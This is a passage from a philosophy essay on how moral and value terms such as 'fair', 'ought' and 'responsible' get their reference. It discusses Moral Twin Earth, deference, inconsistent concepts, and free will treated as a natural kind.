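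Most of Boyd's defenders either explain away the intuition or change the theory of reference, but Väyrynen argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that Boyd's original theory needs neither. One way to explain the intuition is to say that the two people disagree without meaning the same thing. If Ann says "Let's leave" and Ben says "Let's stay", they disagree about what to do, but neither has contradicted the other. David Copp and David Merli suggest that people on the two planets disagree in this kind of way. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argue more generally that real disagreement doesn't require shared concepts. Kavetski (2025) argues that neither Merli's proposal nor Plunkett and Sundell's solves the problem for naturalistic realists, who hold that moral properties are natural ones.

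An externalist about "fair" who accepts these proposals loses one reason for being an externalist. Externalism was attractive partly because it let Ann and Ben contradict each other about fairness while accepting different principles. If they disagree only about what to do with the money, two people who mean different things by "fair" could disagree in the same way.

Merli has also argued that the intuition fades once we fill in the story. Suppose both planets have finished their moral inquiries. We think we have decisive objections to their theory, they think they have decisive replies, and neither side can persuade the other. We might then doubt that we are talking about the same thing. McPherson answers that it depends on what finishing means. If inquiry stopped because of effective propaganda, the two planets could still be talking about the same thing. If it stopped because people had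 inquired as they ideally should, the planets would presumably disagree about what ideal inquiry is, and we could tell a new Twin Earth story about "ideal".

### Are the intuitions evidence?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the intuition in step 6 but denies that it is evidence about what English words mean. In Putnam's story we use our own word when we refuse to call a glass of XYZ "water", but in Horgan and Timmons's story we have to judge whether a word in an imaginary foreign language means the same as one of ours. Knowing how to use "elm" doesn't enable anyone to tell which words in imaginary languages would translate it, and Dowell sees no reason to expect more from knowing how to use "right".

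She supports this with facts about how children learn words. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many from a single encounter, and blind children learn words as fast as sighted ones. A blind child might recognize water by its taste and feel, and know it only from bathtubs and sippy cups. This method would fail in many other places, but it lets the child ask for water and get it. Children also learn moral words early, and it is hard to believe that doing so requires the skills of a linguist deciphering an unknown language.

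Dowell recommends that realists consider a theory like Ruth Millikan's, on which the reference of "water" depends on what has actually kept people's use of the word in agreement. On Earth that was H2O, which people recognized in many different ways. The reference doesn't depend on what anyone would say about XYZ. A realist who treats "right" in the same way makes no prediction about our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth, so those intuitions can't refute her view.

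This is a good reason to be cautious about translating imaginary languages. It works less well against Sinhababu's cases. *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* describes individuals who keep their moral beliefs although they recognize that the beliefs don't match the facts that are meant to determine their content. In one scenario, which Hambly and Yeo retell, certain influences make people's moral views less and less egalitarian. Suppose Ann learns that something similar has happened in her town, so that people's use of "fair" now depends mainly on what protects the rich. She will think that the rich have misled her neighbors, and perhaps her, about fairness, rather than conclude that protecting the rich is fair.

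Ann is using her own word, so she doesn't need to translate anything. A follower of Millikan could still say that she is mistaken about what it refers to. But then we should be equally willing to set aside our refusal to call XYZ water, which did much to persuade philosophers of externalism. Dowell could accept this, since she wants to judge theories of reference by how well they explain communication. But it isn't obvious that the best explanation of how people in the town communicate would have "fair" refer to whatever protects the rich.

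### Goodness as a moral kind

Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, keeps the causal part of Boyd's theory but changes the sort of kind that "good" refers to. Samples of water belong to many kinds at once. If all the water we had ever encountered had been at 60 degrees Fahrenheit, "water" still wouldn't refer to liquid at that temperature, because we rely on chemistry to determine which kind matters. For "good", he thinks, we rely on moral theory, so the word refers to a moral kind, which need not be one that any science recognizes.

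This gives an answer to Horgan and Timmons. Suppose that pleasures have regulated our use of "good", and that satisfied preferences have regulated its use on Twin Earth. The two might still be examples of one moral kind, as ice and steam are examples of one chemical kind, and then people on both planets would be talking about goodness. Sayre-McCord thinks we already treat people on Earth this way. Followers of John Rawls judge institutions by his two principles of justice, utilitarians by whether they promote happiness, and egalitarians by whether they distribute goods equally. We take all of them to be arguing about justice because we assume that their criteria developed in response to examples of it.

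The theory also limits how badly a community can misapply a moral term before the term means something else. Sayre-McCord imagines people who apply "justice" only to whatever conforms to their existing rules, when neither the rules nor what conforms to them is even approximately just. He thinks they are talking about social approval, even if they use the word to guide their actions just as we do. We would still disagree with them about how to act, but not about justice. Horgan and Timmons would say the opposite, and not everyone will share his intuition. He suspects that our intuitions depend on our moral views. Someone firmly convinced that goodness is pleasure should be willing to say that a word regulated by anything else doesn't mean "good", and people who are unwilling to say this probably aren't convinced.

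McPherson poses a dilemma for Sayre-McCord about the moral inquiry that identifies these kinds. If it is just what moral philosophers now do, different properties could regulate it on different planets. If it is inquiry that gets things right, a naturalist still has to explain what "right" refers to there, and Horgan and Timmons can ask about that word too. The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants to explain moral reference in non-moral terms. Sayre-McCord tries to avoid such commitments, so he can say that we have to use moral judgment to find out what moral words refer to, just as we use chemistry to find out what "water" refers to.

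In the town, this would mean that F1 and F2 are rival attempts to describe fairness, and that people should test them as they test any moral theory. But it doesn't guarantee that "fair" refers to anything. Sayre-McCord allows that a moral term might turn out like "phlogiston", an old chemical term for a substance that doesn't exist. Jeremy Bentham thought this about "rights" and called talk of them "nonsense upon stilts".

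### Reference magnets

David Lewis's suggestion that some properties are more eligible than others to be meant offers another way for the two planets' moral terms to share a reference. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied it to Moral Twin Earth. In *Realism, Meta-semantics, and Risk* (2016), Dunaway explains the idea by comparing pairs of communities that use a word slightly differently.

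| Word | Both communities apply it to | Only one also applies it to | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gold" | the element gold | some pieces of iron pyrite | yes |
| "red" | surfaces reflecting light of 620–750 nanometers | surfaces reflecting light of 600–620 nanometers | no |
| "salad" | dishes made mostly of lettuce | dishes made mostly of spinach, corn, cabbage or couscous | no |

People who call pyrite gold are making a mistake about gold, but people who call a couscous dish a salad just use "salad" more broadly. Dunaway attributes this difference to gold being a fairly fundamental property. This makes it a magnet for reference, so a community can refer to it while using the word imperfectly. No comparable property fixes what "salad" refers to. If obligation is also a magnet, communities that apply "ought" to different acts can still refer to the same thing and disagree about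 it.

Even with a reference magnet, a word's reference can change if people's use of it changes enough, and Dunaway thinks this creates a problem about knowledge. Suppose you correctly believe that Alice, given her finances and responsibilities, ought to give a tenth of her income to charity. But suppose your community had gradually come to use "ought" only for acts that typical people could manage without great distress. If the change had gone far enough, "ought" would refer to a different property, which Alice's donation lacks. You would still have said "Alice ought to give" for the same reasons, but it would have been false, because what you mean depends partly on your community.

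If that could easily have happened, your actual belief was true only by luck, and philosophers generally agree that such beliefs aren't knowledge. Dunaway thinks realists needn't be skeptics, because a community's use of "ought" may be far from the point at which its reference would shift, and its members can then have moral knowledge. But he suggests that they can never know that they have it, because for all they can tell, their use is close to that point.

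This worry applies to any theory on which other people's usage helps to fix your meaning, not just to theories that appeal to magnets, because on any such theory the reference of your words can change without your noticing. It also seems less damaging than it sounds. Most of us can't rule out that "gold" is about to change its reference, but we don't usually think this stops us from knowing that we know a ring is gold.

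A bigger problem for this dispute is identifying which property is the magnet. Schroeter and Schroeter doubt that there is any principled way to rank a property that justifies acts against one that explains behavior in a society. Even if obligation has an underlying nature, as gold does, fairness in dividing things could be more like salad, which has none. Magnets also don't explain Dreier's case of the two words. If people on Moral Twin Earth had a word that picked out the most fundamental property in the area but never used the word to decide anything, it would be odd to translate that word as "ought".

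### Knowing what we ought to do, and doing it

In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson defends realism about value within an externalist picture of meaning. Sharon Street had objected that another community's "good" could refer to a different property, and that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes would make either word better. Williamson replies that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that one of them may be using the more natural distinction.

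Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees with all of this but thinks it leaves out what matters. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we ought-twin not to, where "ought-twin" expresses the property that "ought" picks out on Moral Twin Earth. Someone could know both facts and still have to decide whether to kill. Knowing everything about semantics wouldn't help her, because which property English speakers call "ought" is irrelevant to whether the one person should die.

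Saying that our property is more natural doesn't help either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts*, in which two communities call different foods "tasty". If one community's word picks out a more fundamental property, perhaps because its members like any food that contains a certain chemical element, that doesn't show that they have better taste.

A realist could reply that wondering what to do just is wondering what one ought to do, so knowing what one ought to do settles the question. Clarke-Doane responds that if "settling" is another factual relation, we can describe a twin version of it too. If settling is instead making up one's mind, then deciding involves something besides knowing a fact, as non-cognitivists have always said. This seems right about decisions, but it isn't an objection to externalism about reference, since he grants that "ought"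 refers and that we can know what we ought to do. It does suggest that if part of the meaning of "ought" ties the word to deciding, neither causal relations nor reference magnets will supply that part.

### Words for deciding

Ralph Wedgwood builds the tie to deciding into the meaning. On his account, the basic rules for reasoning with a concept make it the concept it is. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, sets out Wedgwood's rule for the concept of one act being a better thing for me to do, all things considered, than another. Accepting that x is better than y commits me to intending to do x rather than y, if I do either. "Commits" here means that if it is rational for me to accept the judgment, it is also rational for me to have the intention, at least if the question comes up.

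Wedgwood then uses the rule to find the referent. We interpret "and" by looking for a meaning that makes the usual inferences preserve truth. Similarly, we interpret "better" by looking for a relation that makes the rule work, given that intentions as well as beliefs can be correct or incorrect. The relation has to hold between x and y exactly when it is correct for me to prefer x to y. So people on Earth and Moral Twin Earth who follow the same rule refer to the same relation, whatever has regulated their use of the word. If the twins don't follow the rule, their word doesn't bear on action as ours does, and it is no longer implausible that it means something else.

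Sinclair agrees that practical rules distinguish moral concepts, but he denies that they can connect us with a real property. Wedgwood's rule links one state of mind with another. Someone could follow it perfectly while her judgments about what is better responded to nothing outside her head. If a concept referred to a worldly property, we would expect anyone who had mastered it to be at least somewhat sensitive to that property. The rules for "not" are also entirely internal, and few people think that "not" refers to anything in the world.

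Wedgwood says there are independent arguments that moral concepts refer to properties, so the rule only has to determine which ones. Sinclair answers that two concepts could then have the same rule even though only one referred to a real property, and it is hard to see how concepts that people master in exactly the same way could differ like that. He concludes that anyone who explains moral concepts by their conceptual roles should be a non-cognitivist.

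The objection is strong if the rule alone fixes the reference. But Wedgwood also assumes that intentions can be correct or incorrect, and his account depends heavily on that assumption. The rule singles out a relation if and only if there are facts about which intentions are correct. Even then, we learn nothing about where the relation holds by following the rule.

### The return of a principle

An externalist who answers Moral Twin Earth by appealing to practical role concedes that a person must be disposed to follow a certain rule to have the concept of what she ought to do. This rule does the same job as a constitutive principle, even though it is not a sentence that people accept, as F1 is. Williamson's argument against constitutive principles applies to it as well. Schroeter and Schroeter point out that people can become disaffected or cynical without losing their competence with moral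 terms. Wedgwood can reply that his rule concerns what is best all things considered, so someone who has merely stopped caring about morality is no counterexample. That reply is plausible for the all-things-considered "ought", but it isn't available for "fair", since plenty of people knowingly do unfair things because they think they have better reasons.

A practical rule on its own is not inconsistent. It tells people what follows from judging that an act is best, but not when to make that judgment, so nobody can use it to derive a contradiction. Trouble starts when a word also has a descriptive rule. Suppose that understanding "fair" requires F1 and also this rule:

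- P: If a division is fair, it is correct to leave it as it is.

F1 implies that Ann and Ben's split is fair, and P then implies that it is correct to leave it as it is. But if Ben in fact ought to hand over some of his 50 pounds, no property can satisfy both F1 and P. "Fair" would then have the same structure as "boche". This conflict arises without F2, but it depends on a moral fact about what Ben ought to do.

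A practical role could also conflict with causal regulation. Copp and David Brink have proposed hybrid theories on which reference depends partly on a description and partly on causes. McPherson thinks such theories have to avoid two objections. If the description is too strong, they face G. E. Moore's point that someone who understands "good" can always sensibly ask whether what fits a proposed definition is good. If it is too weak, the Moral Twin Earth objection applies again, and if all the ingredients are weak, they may not fix a reference at all. For "fair", strong ingredients could be a problem too. In a town where the powerful punish anyone who complains, people might go on working together only under divisions that favor the powerful. Workability would then regulate the word, while P would require a property that makes it correct to leave a division alone, and a division could easily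 have one of these properties without the other.

Hambly and Yeo mention Zhao's related objection that Boyd's theory conflicts with a non-negotiable belief that moral properties are not identical to descriptive ones. On Zhao's view, no descriptive property could count as goodness, just as nothing without supernatural powers could count as a witch. If the belief about moral properties is non-negotiable, Boyd's cluster of human goods can't be what "good" refers to, however well it regulates the word. But many philosophers reject the belief without seeming to misunderstand "good", so it is no easier to defend as non-negotiable than the error theorists' claim about reasons.

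An externalist can avoid the conflict for the all-things-considered "ought" by treating only the practical rule as constitutive and counting everything else people accept about what they ought to do as opinion. The word is then consistent, though it may still be empty, because Mackie could be right that nothing makes an intention correct for people regardless of what they want. This is much harder for "fair". If someone left alone every division he called "fair" but saw no connection between fairness and what people receive, contribute or need, we would doubt that he understood the word. So "fair" seems to need some descriptive content as well as a practical role, though perhaps no particular descriptive principle.

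## When would deference remove an inconsistency from a value term?

So far Ann and Ben's town has had no authority on fairness to defer to. Suppose now that the townspeople took the word "fair" from a nearby city and use it to mean whatever people in the city mean by it. Everyone in the town still accepts F1, that a division is fair if the shares are equal, and F2, that a division is not fair if someone who contributed more gets no more. Whether deferring to the city removes the inconsistency depends on what people there mean by "fair".

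### A city that uses "fair" coherently

Suppose that people in the city call a division fair if and only if the shares match the contributions, and that F1 reached the town through a schoolbook in which two children always did the same amount of work and got the same amount of money. The town's children drew the wrong lesson and later taught it to their own children. In that case "fair" means the same in the town as in the city, Ann and Ben's 50–50 split wasn't fair, and F1 is just a false belief that everyone in the town holds. They are in the position of Burge's patient, who thought that arthritis could spread to the thigh.

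This outcome requires that the town's own principles play no part in fixing what "fair" means there. We could check by telling the townspeople how the city uses the word. If they said they must have been wrong about equal shares, they were probably borrowing the city's meaning. With a real value term, though, many people would say the city was wrong about fairness. The town could also stop borrowing the city's meaning over time. If it lost touch with the city for three hundred years and went on teaching F1, its word would probably come to mean something else, as "Madagascar" did.

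An inconsistency theorist can accept all of this. Eklund could say that the city's principles are the constitutive ones, and that nobody in the town is fully competent with "fair". It would be odd to say that about a whole town's grasp of "chair", but not about its grasp of "quasar".

### A city with the same problem

If people in the city also accept F1 and F2, and both principles help to fix what "fair" means there, the town's word has the same conflict. Deference can even give an inconsistent word to someone whose own opinions are consistent. Suppose Dora moves to the town, accepts only F1, and means by "fair" whatever the city means. Her beliefs about fairness are consistent, but her word has the same conflicting principles as everyone else's. Children are in this position with "true". They learn it from people who follow T-In and T-Out, and even the best logicians have no agreed, paradox-free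 use of the word for them to defer to.

Although the inconsistency remains, deference keeps Ann and Ben's quarrel from being merely verbal. Under the best-fit rule, they seemed to mean different things by "fair" if they gave F1 and F2 different weights. If both of them defer to the city, only the city's weights count, so they mean the same thing and at most one of them is right about the 50 pounds.

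### One property, or none

Perhaps the city's use of "fair" depends on something in the world, as the use of "water" depends on H2O. If a single property underlies that use, at least one of F1 and F2 is false, since no property satisfies both. Causal regulation is one account of how a property could underlie the use of a moral word. Any such account requires that no other property be an equally good candidate for what the word refers to. In that case, deference only passes the city's reference on to the town.

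Externalists can't show that this condition holds just by saying that "fair" works like "water". *Conjuring Ethics from Words* makes this point about "practical wisdom". If a causal link makes the phrase refer to practical wisdom, the only thing left to investigate is practical wisdom itself, and the theory of meaning doesn't help us do that. Similarly, someone who thinks that one property underlies "fair" still has to find it before she can say whether F1 or F2 is false.

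She might find nothing. Suppose that people in the city took their verdicts from an oracle who claimed to see a glow around fair divisions, and that they cared about nothing else. There is no glow, and the oracle was guessing. If nothing else comes close enough to what they meant, "fair" is empty and no division is fair. F1 is then false, because some divisions are equal. F2 is trivially true, because it says only that certain divisions aren't fair. This removes the contradiction. Ann can truthfully tell Ben that their split wasn't fair, but it wouldn't have been fair if she had taken 75 pounds either.

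### Jade and Newtonian mass

The search might also turn up two properties. In an example that Putnam made famous, people called certain green stones "jade" long before anyone knew that they were two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. We now call both jade. If "fair" is like "jade", a division is fair when it is either equal or proportional to contribution. In that case, Ann and Ben's split was fair, F1 is true and F2 is false.

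This treatment works well for "jade" because people who used the word had no firm belief that excluded either mineral. But F2 excludes equal splits between people who contributed unequally, so we could group equal and proportional divisions together only if people in the city relied on F2 much less than they seemed to.

Hartry Field's example of "mass", which Eklund uses to explain indeterminate reference, is closer to the town's problem because it also involves two principles that conflict. Physicists before Einstein accepted both of these:

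- M1: An object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity.
- M2: An object's mass is the same however fast it is moving relative to the person measuring it.

According to relativity, no quantity satisfies both M1 and M2. If an object with a rest mass of 4 kilograms passes you at 60 percent of the speed of light, its relativistic mass is 5 kilograms, and its momentum is its relativistic mass times its velocity. So relativistic mass satisfies only M1, and rest mass satisfies only M2. At everyday speeds the two masses are almost equal, which is why nobody noticed the conflict, just as nobody in a town where everyone works equally hard would notice a conflict between F1 and F2.

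If Field was right that the older physicists' word "mass" was indeterminate between these quantities, a physicist who said that the object's mass was more than 3 kilograms would have been right on either interpretation. If she had said that it was exactly 4 kilograms, her claim would have been neither determinately true nor determinately false. If a schoolteacher meant by "mass" whatever physicists meant, the schoolteacher's word would have been indeterminate in the same way.

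If "fair" in the city is indeterminate in the same way, no interpretation makes both F1 and F2 true, so nobody has to accept a contradiction. But Ann and Ben only wanted an answer about their split, and they don't get one, just as with a tie under the best-fit rule.

### Two authorities

Finally, suppose that Ann's family came from the city, where "fair" means proportional, and Ben's came from a port, where it means equal. If each of them defers to the place their family came from, Ann is right that the split wasn't fair and Ben is right that it was, because they mean different things. If everyone in the town defers to both places at once, and neither place outranks the other, there is no single meaning for them to borrow. If they agreed that the city outranks the port, they would again have one source.

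The possible results for F1, F2 and the 50 pounds are as follows.

| Where the meaning comes from | What this requires | F1 | F2 | Was the 50–50 split fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A city that uses "fair" for proportional division | The town adds nothing to the meaning | false | true | no |
| A city that accepts F1 and F2 | Both principles help to fix the meaning there | not true together with F2 | not true together with F1 | depends on what fits best, if anything does |
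| One underlying property, such as workability | No rival has as good a claim | false | false | only if Ann and Ben would work together again |
| No underlying property | Nothing comes close enough | false | trivially true | no |
| Two properties, treated like the two kinds of jade | People's use groups them together | true | false | yes |
| Two properties, treated like the two kinds of mass | Nothing favors either one | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled |
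| Two authorities | Neither outranks the other | depends on the authority | depends on the authority | depends on the authority |

Deference itself removes the inconsistency only where the source already uses the term coherently. In other cases, either facts about the world remove it or it remains. To know which case a real value term belongs to, we have to look at how people use it and what they apply it to. Philosophers have done this in most detail for "free" and "responsible".

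### Blame and ultimate control

People use "responsible" to decide who deserves blame, and philosophers usually understand free will as the control over one's actions that responsibility requires. The supposed inconsistency is between two principles:

- R1: People who knowingly do wrong when nobody is forcing them are responsible for it and deserve blame.
- R2: People are responsible for what they do only if they have ultimate control over it, which means that they must also be responsible for the way they are.

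The best-known argument that nobody could have ultimate control comes from Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. He imagines that you are on your way to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone outside the shop collecting money for Oxfam. Say that you buy the cake. His argument, applied to your choice, goes like this:

1. You bought the cake because of the way you are, for example because you like cake more than you care about strangers.
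2. So to be truly responsible for buying it, you must be truly responsible for being that way.
3. For that, you must have deliberately chosen to be that way.
4. You could have made such a choice only on the basis of preferences and values that you already had.
5. To be truly responsible for that choice, you must have chosen those earlier preferences too, on the basis of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
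6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson's argument doesn't depend on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If chance helped to make you the way you are, you aren't responsible for that either.

People knowingly do wrong, so R1 and R2 can't both be true if Strawson is right. He concludes that nothing could meet the conditions for true responsibility, which is more like Mackie's conclusion about wrongness than a claim that the concept is inconsistent. But he does find conflicting tendencies in ordinary thought. When pressed, people are ready to agree that they must be answerable for how they are. They also tend to think that anyone who is fully aware of facing a choice is responsible for it, however she came to have her character.

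Strawson reports that the argument convinces almost all the students he has discussed it with. These students may not be typical, but Kant evidently found something like R2 compelling too, since he held that people create their own characters. But Strawson also says that even someone who accepts the argument will feel, on the steps of the shop, that the choice is entirely up to her. Her experience is rather like that of working through the liar paradox.

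But it is weaker evidence about meaning, because the feeling could come from what it is like to make a choice, not from the word "responsible". R2 also does badly on Scharp's conversational test. If a judge says that a thief is responsible for a theft although he never chose his own character, hardly anyone would ask what she means by "responsible". Strawson himself says he is talking about a special kind of responsibility, the kind that must exist if it even makes sense that eternal torment in hell could be just. Someone could reject R2 by saying that ordinary blame requires less.

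Deferring to other people doesn't settle the matter. Ordinary speakers who defer to one another inherit both tendencies Strawson describes. If they defer to philosophers, their authorities conflict, because compatibilists think people could act freely even if determinism were true and incompatibilists deny it. Some externalists have therefore looked to the actions themselves.

### Robot cats and free acts

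Putnam imagined discovering that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. Many philosophers think we should then say that cats are robots, not that there have never been any cats, even though being an animal had seemed part of the concept of a cat.

Heller (1996), in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*, applies this to free action. Critics of compatibilism often describe mad scientists who secretly control someone's decisions. The victim meets a compatibilist's proposed conditions for acting freely but doesn't seem free. Heller replies that such cases might refute every compatibilist analysis of our *concept* of free action without refuting a compatibilist account of what free actions essentially are.

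Turner (2013), in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*, restates the argument in terms of how words get their reference. Roughly, it goes:

1. "Free act" is a natural kind term, like "cat" or "water". It refers to whatever shares the deep explanatory structure of the acts that people pointed to when they introduced it.
2. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature determined those acts.
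3. So if determinism is true, some acts are free although the past and the laws of nature determined them.

The argument doesn't prove compatibilism. Heller grants that if determinism is false, "free act" may refer to something that determinism would rule out. But if determinism is true, people who think it rules out freedom have a false belief about free acts, like the people in Putnam's story who think that cats are animals.

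We can extend the reasoning to R2. Suppose "responsible" refers to whatever relation people stand in to the acts for which we most confidently blame them. Strawson's own argument implies that none of those people had ultimate control, so responsibility wouldn't require it, and R2 would be false. This would be a case where one property underlies the use of the word.

As Turner reports, Russell Daw and Torin Alter object that "free" may not be a natural kind term. This doubt is reasonable. All cats share a biology, but the acts we call free, such as buying a cake, signing a contract and confessing to a crime, may share no deep structure that other human behavior lacks.

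Daw and Alter also use one of Peter van Inwagen's examples against Heller. Suppose that Martians implant a device in every person's brain at birth and use it to control everything that person thinks and does. The acts that people pointed to when they introduced "free act" were all under Martian control, so by Heller's reasoning, some acts under Martian control are free. But if we discovered the devices, we would surely conclude that nobody had ever acted freely. "Free act" differs in this way from "cat", because we are willing to say that cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars.

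### How wrong can we be about what we point to?

Turner answers the Martian objection by comparing "free" with "solid". Before learning any physics, most people would agree that a solid thing has no empty space in it. Physicists then taught us that bricks and tables are largely empty space. We still count them as solid because the forces between their particles make them behave much as we expected solid things to.

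Now suppose that every object is a thin shell around a vacuum, and that whenever someone cuts one open, a demon instantly covers the cut with a new surface. If we discovered this, we would say that bricks aren't solid after all. So the examples we are confident about help to fix what a word refers to, but only if they aren't too different from what we took them to be. Turner suggests that Heller can say the same about "free act". Acts controlled by Martians are too far from our conception of freedom for the term to apply to them, but determined acts may not be.

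Turner's reason for treating the two differently is that our conception of freedom developed to help us decide when to blame and praise people. That decision has always depended on whether someone else was manipulating the person, but not on whether the microscopic state of the universe fixed her action. This is a good reason to give less weight to the belief that determinism excludes freedom. R2 is harder to dismiss, because people sometimes excuse a criminal after learning about his terrible childhood, so who made him the way he is has some place in ordinary blame. But they rarely excuse everybody on the grounds that nobody chose their own childhood.

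If we accept this reply, we have to weigh principles again, which externalism seemed to let us avoid. Turner admits that his approach still requires us to analyze our concepts, because we have to know how central each part of our conception is. Externalists and defenders of the best-fit rule would then be asking much the same question about R2, and would differ mainly in how much weight they give to the examples.

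It also matters which statements people would withdraw if they learned more. In Turner's simplified history, people once said that whales were fish but were already disposed to withdraw this if they learned enough biology, which is a reason to think "fish" never applied to whales. If people would stop calling anyone free on learning that determinism was true, "free" might likewise not apply to anyone in a deterministic world. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues described deterministic worlds to non-philosophers, including one in which a supercomputer could predict everything a person would do long before her birth. About two-thirds of participants said that the people described acted freely, so they presumably wouldn't withdraw the word. The remaining third might not either, since someone who thinks determinism excludes freedom could give up that opinion on learning that determinism is true, as van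 Inwagen has said he would.

These experiments don't test R2, because the descriptions don't cover whether people must be responsible for their own characters. Strawson's students are closer to a test. He says they accept the conclusion in discussion, but he doesn't think that people can stop believing in true responsibility when they face a choice.

### Can responsibility have an impossible essence?

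In *Is Responsibility Essentially Impossible?*, Hurley (2000) argues that it is hard for an essence to be impossible, because an essence is supposed to have explanatory depth. This counts against a philosopher who insists that R2 states the essence of responsibility and that nobody can be responsible. She applies the argument to two kinds of theory about how words refer: context-driven theories, on which a word's reference depends on the actual cases in which people use it, and theory-driven ones, on which it depends on what people believe about the thing. Context-driven theories usually make it harder to claim that something doesn't exist, though Hurley warns against exaggerating this. She concludes that even if nobody can choose the basis of every choice, it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible.

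For "water" this seems right. H2O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, and a substance that couldn't exist would explain nothing about the stuff in lakes. It is less clear that responsibility has to explain what people do. Strawson uses it to ask whether punishment could ever be just. A condition can be necessary for justice even if nobody meets it, so he could accept Hurley's point about explanation and still say that punishing people requires ultimate control. Answering him requires an argument about what makes punishment just, which a theory of reference doesn't provide.

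Oisín Deery gives the most developed account of free action as a natural kind. In *Reference and Free Will*, Deery argues that the concept of free action refers to something, and so free actions exist, if and only if the paradigm cases of free action form a natural kind. Deery holds that they plausibly do, so free actions plausibly exist. This argument avoids the question of whether freedom is compatible with determinism, which most discussions of free will fail to get past.

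The second premise depends on the kind of cluster that Boyd used for "good". In *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, Deery says that people usually choose freely as long as they exercise a set of capacities related in the right ways to each other and to the world. If most of us have most of these capacities, causal regulation keeps the concept connected to choices of that kind. This answers the worry that free acts have no deep structure in common, because members of a cluster kind needn't all share a single underlying feature.

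Deery thinks his view also overcomes the objection about Martians. If the Martians' devices replaced our capacities for thinking about what to do, we wouldn't have been exercising those capacities in the cases we called free. If the devices worked through our own reasoning, it is less obvious whether we could have been free, and philosophers disagree about this.

The premise most likely to be false is that the concept refers *only if* the paradigm cases form a natural kind. "Chair" refers to chairs although nobody thinks that chairs are a natural kind. And even if there is a natural kind of sophisticated decision-making, an incompatibilist can agree that people make such decisions but deny that they deserve blame for them. To show that R1 is true, Deery has to show both that people have been pointing to this kind and that it is what makes blame appropriate.

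### Do paradigm cases fix the reference even of "cat"?

Heller and Deery assume that natural kind terms refer roughly as Kripke and Putnam described, and extend the account to freedom. In *Ambiguous Reference* (2016), Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon report experiments in which the account didn't fully fit even terms for ordinary kinds. They argue that, depending on the conversation, people use a natural kind term either for whatever it is causally connected with or only for things that fit the associated description.

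One of Nichols and colleagues' stories is about the catoblepas, an animal that researchers in the Middle Ages described as having a deadly gaze. No animal fits the description, but the description goes back to reports of wildebeest. Catoblepas exist, and are wildebeest, if the word "catoblepas" refers to the animals that gave rise to it, but they have never existed if it refers to whatever fits the description. Nichols and colleagues asked some questions about what a word refers to and others about whether sentences containing it are true. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, report that the context affected which kind of judgment participants made, and that some participants seemed to contradict themselves.

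Earlier experiments had similar results. In two experiments based on stories like the one about robot cats, Nick Braisby and colleagues found that only 58 percent and 76 percent of responses fitted Kripke and Putnam's view. Some participants, 31 percent in one experiment and 15 percent in the other, also gave the same verdict on two statements about Tibby, a robot controlled from Mars: that Tibby is a cat, although we were wrong to think she was a mammal, and that Tibby is not a cat. Tobia, Newman and Knobe likewise concluded that people use two sets of criteria for natural kinds. Their participants relied more on superficial properties in legal settings and more on deep structure in scientific ones.

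If "responsible" also has two readings, R1 and R2 might not conflict. R1 could be true when "responsible" refers to whatever the people we confidently blame have in common, and R2 could be true when it refers to the ultimate responsibility that Strawson describes. Accepting both would then be consistent, just as it is consistent to say that banks lend money and that banks are covered in grass.

There is evidence against the ambiguity, though. Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" to questions about kinds, and only 17 percent did so. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) describes a larger online experiment, in which 600 participants read about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar substance but had a different deep structure. The results didn't confirm the ambiguity theory's predictions. Devitt and Porter add that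 a word is ambiguous only if people regularly use it in each of two ways, and the idea that "water" has two meanings seems never to have occurred to most people.

Devitt and Porter suspected that the earlier questions had steered people's answers, so they retold the catoblepas story and asked participants to write sentences of their own. They removed the animal's deadly gaze, which had made it sound mythical, and explained more fully how biologists had misdescribed real wildebeest. They hoped to vindicate Kripke and Putnam, but still found both kinds of use, and participants still contradicted each other and themselves. They now think that no single theory fits all natural kind terms, because some refer by description, some refer by causal history, some are ambiguous, and some have a single meaning that both factors help to fix. They blame the contradictions on the experiments, including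 their own, arguing that people aren't competent with a word they have just met in a strange story.

This explanation is plausible for "catoblepas", though less so for "cat", a word everyone knows. It should still make inconsistency theorists careful about using contradictory answers as evidence that a word's meaning is inconsistent. If 31 percent of people can contradict themselves about whether a robot is a cat without "cat" having an inconsistent meaning, then contradictory answers about blame don't show that "responsible" has one.

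The results are equally a problem for Heller and Deery, who can't assume that paradigm cases determine what "free act" refers to when people don't consistently treat "cat" that way. Mallon, Machery and colleagues object more generally to what they call arguments from reference, which draw philosophical conclusions from a theory of reference. Heller's argument is one, and so is the argument that nobody is responsible because nothing fits the description we associate with "responsible".

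Shaun Nichols has applied the ambiguity view to free will himself. According to Deery (2022), in *Introduction*, Nichols thinks that "free will" probably refers to something under one legitimate convention and may refer to nothing under another, and that we may choose between them according to our practical interests. Gregg Caruso argues that this position collapses into the view that there is no free will. Kelly McCormick defends Nichols against Caruso but denies that the choice is up to us. Saying that nobody is responsible would fail people whom others have wronged, and she thinks that protecting them matters more than avoiding the risk that holding people responsible will harm wrongdoers who don't deserve it. If she is right, people have to settle a moral question before they can say what "free will" refers to, even if they defer to past usage.

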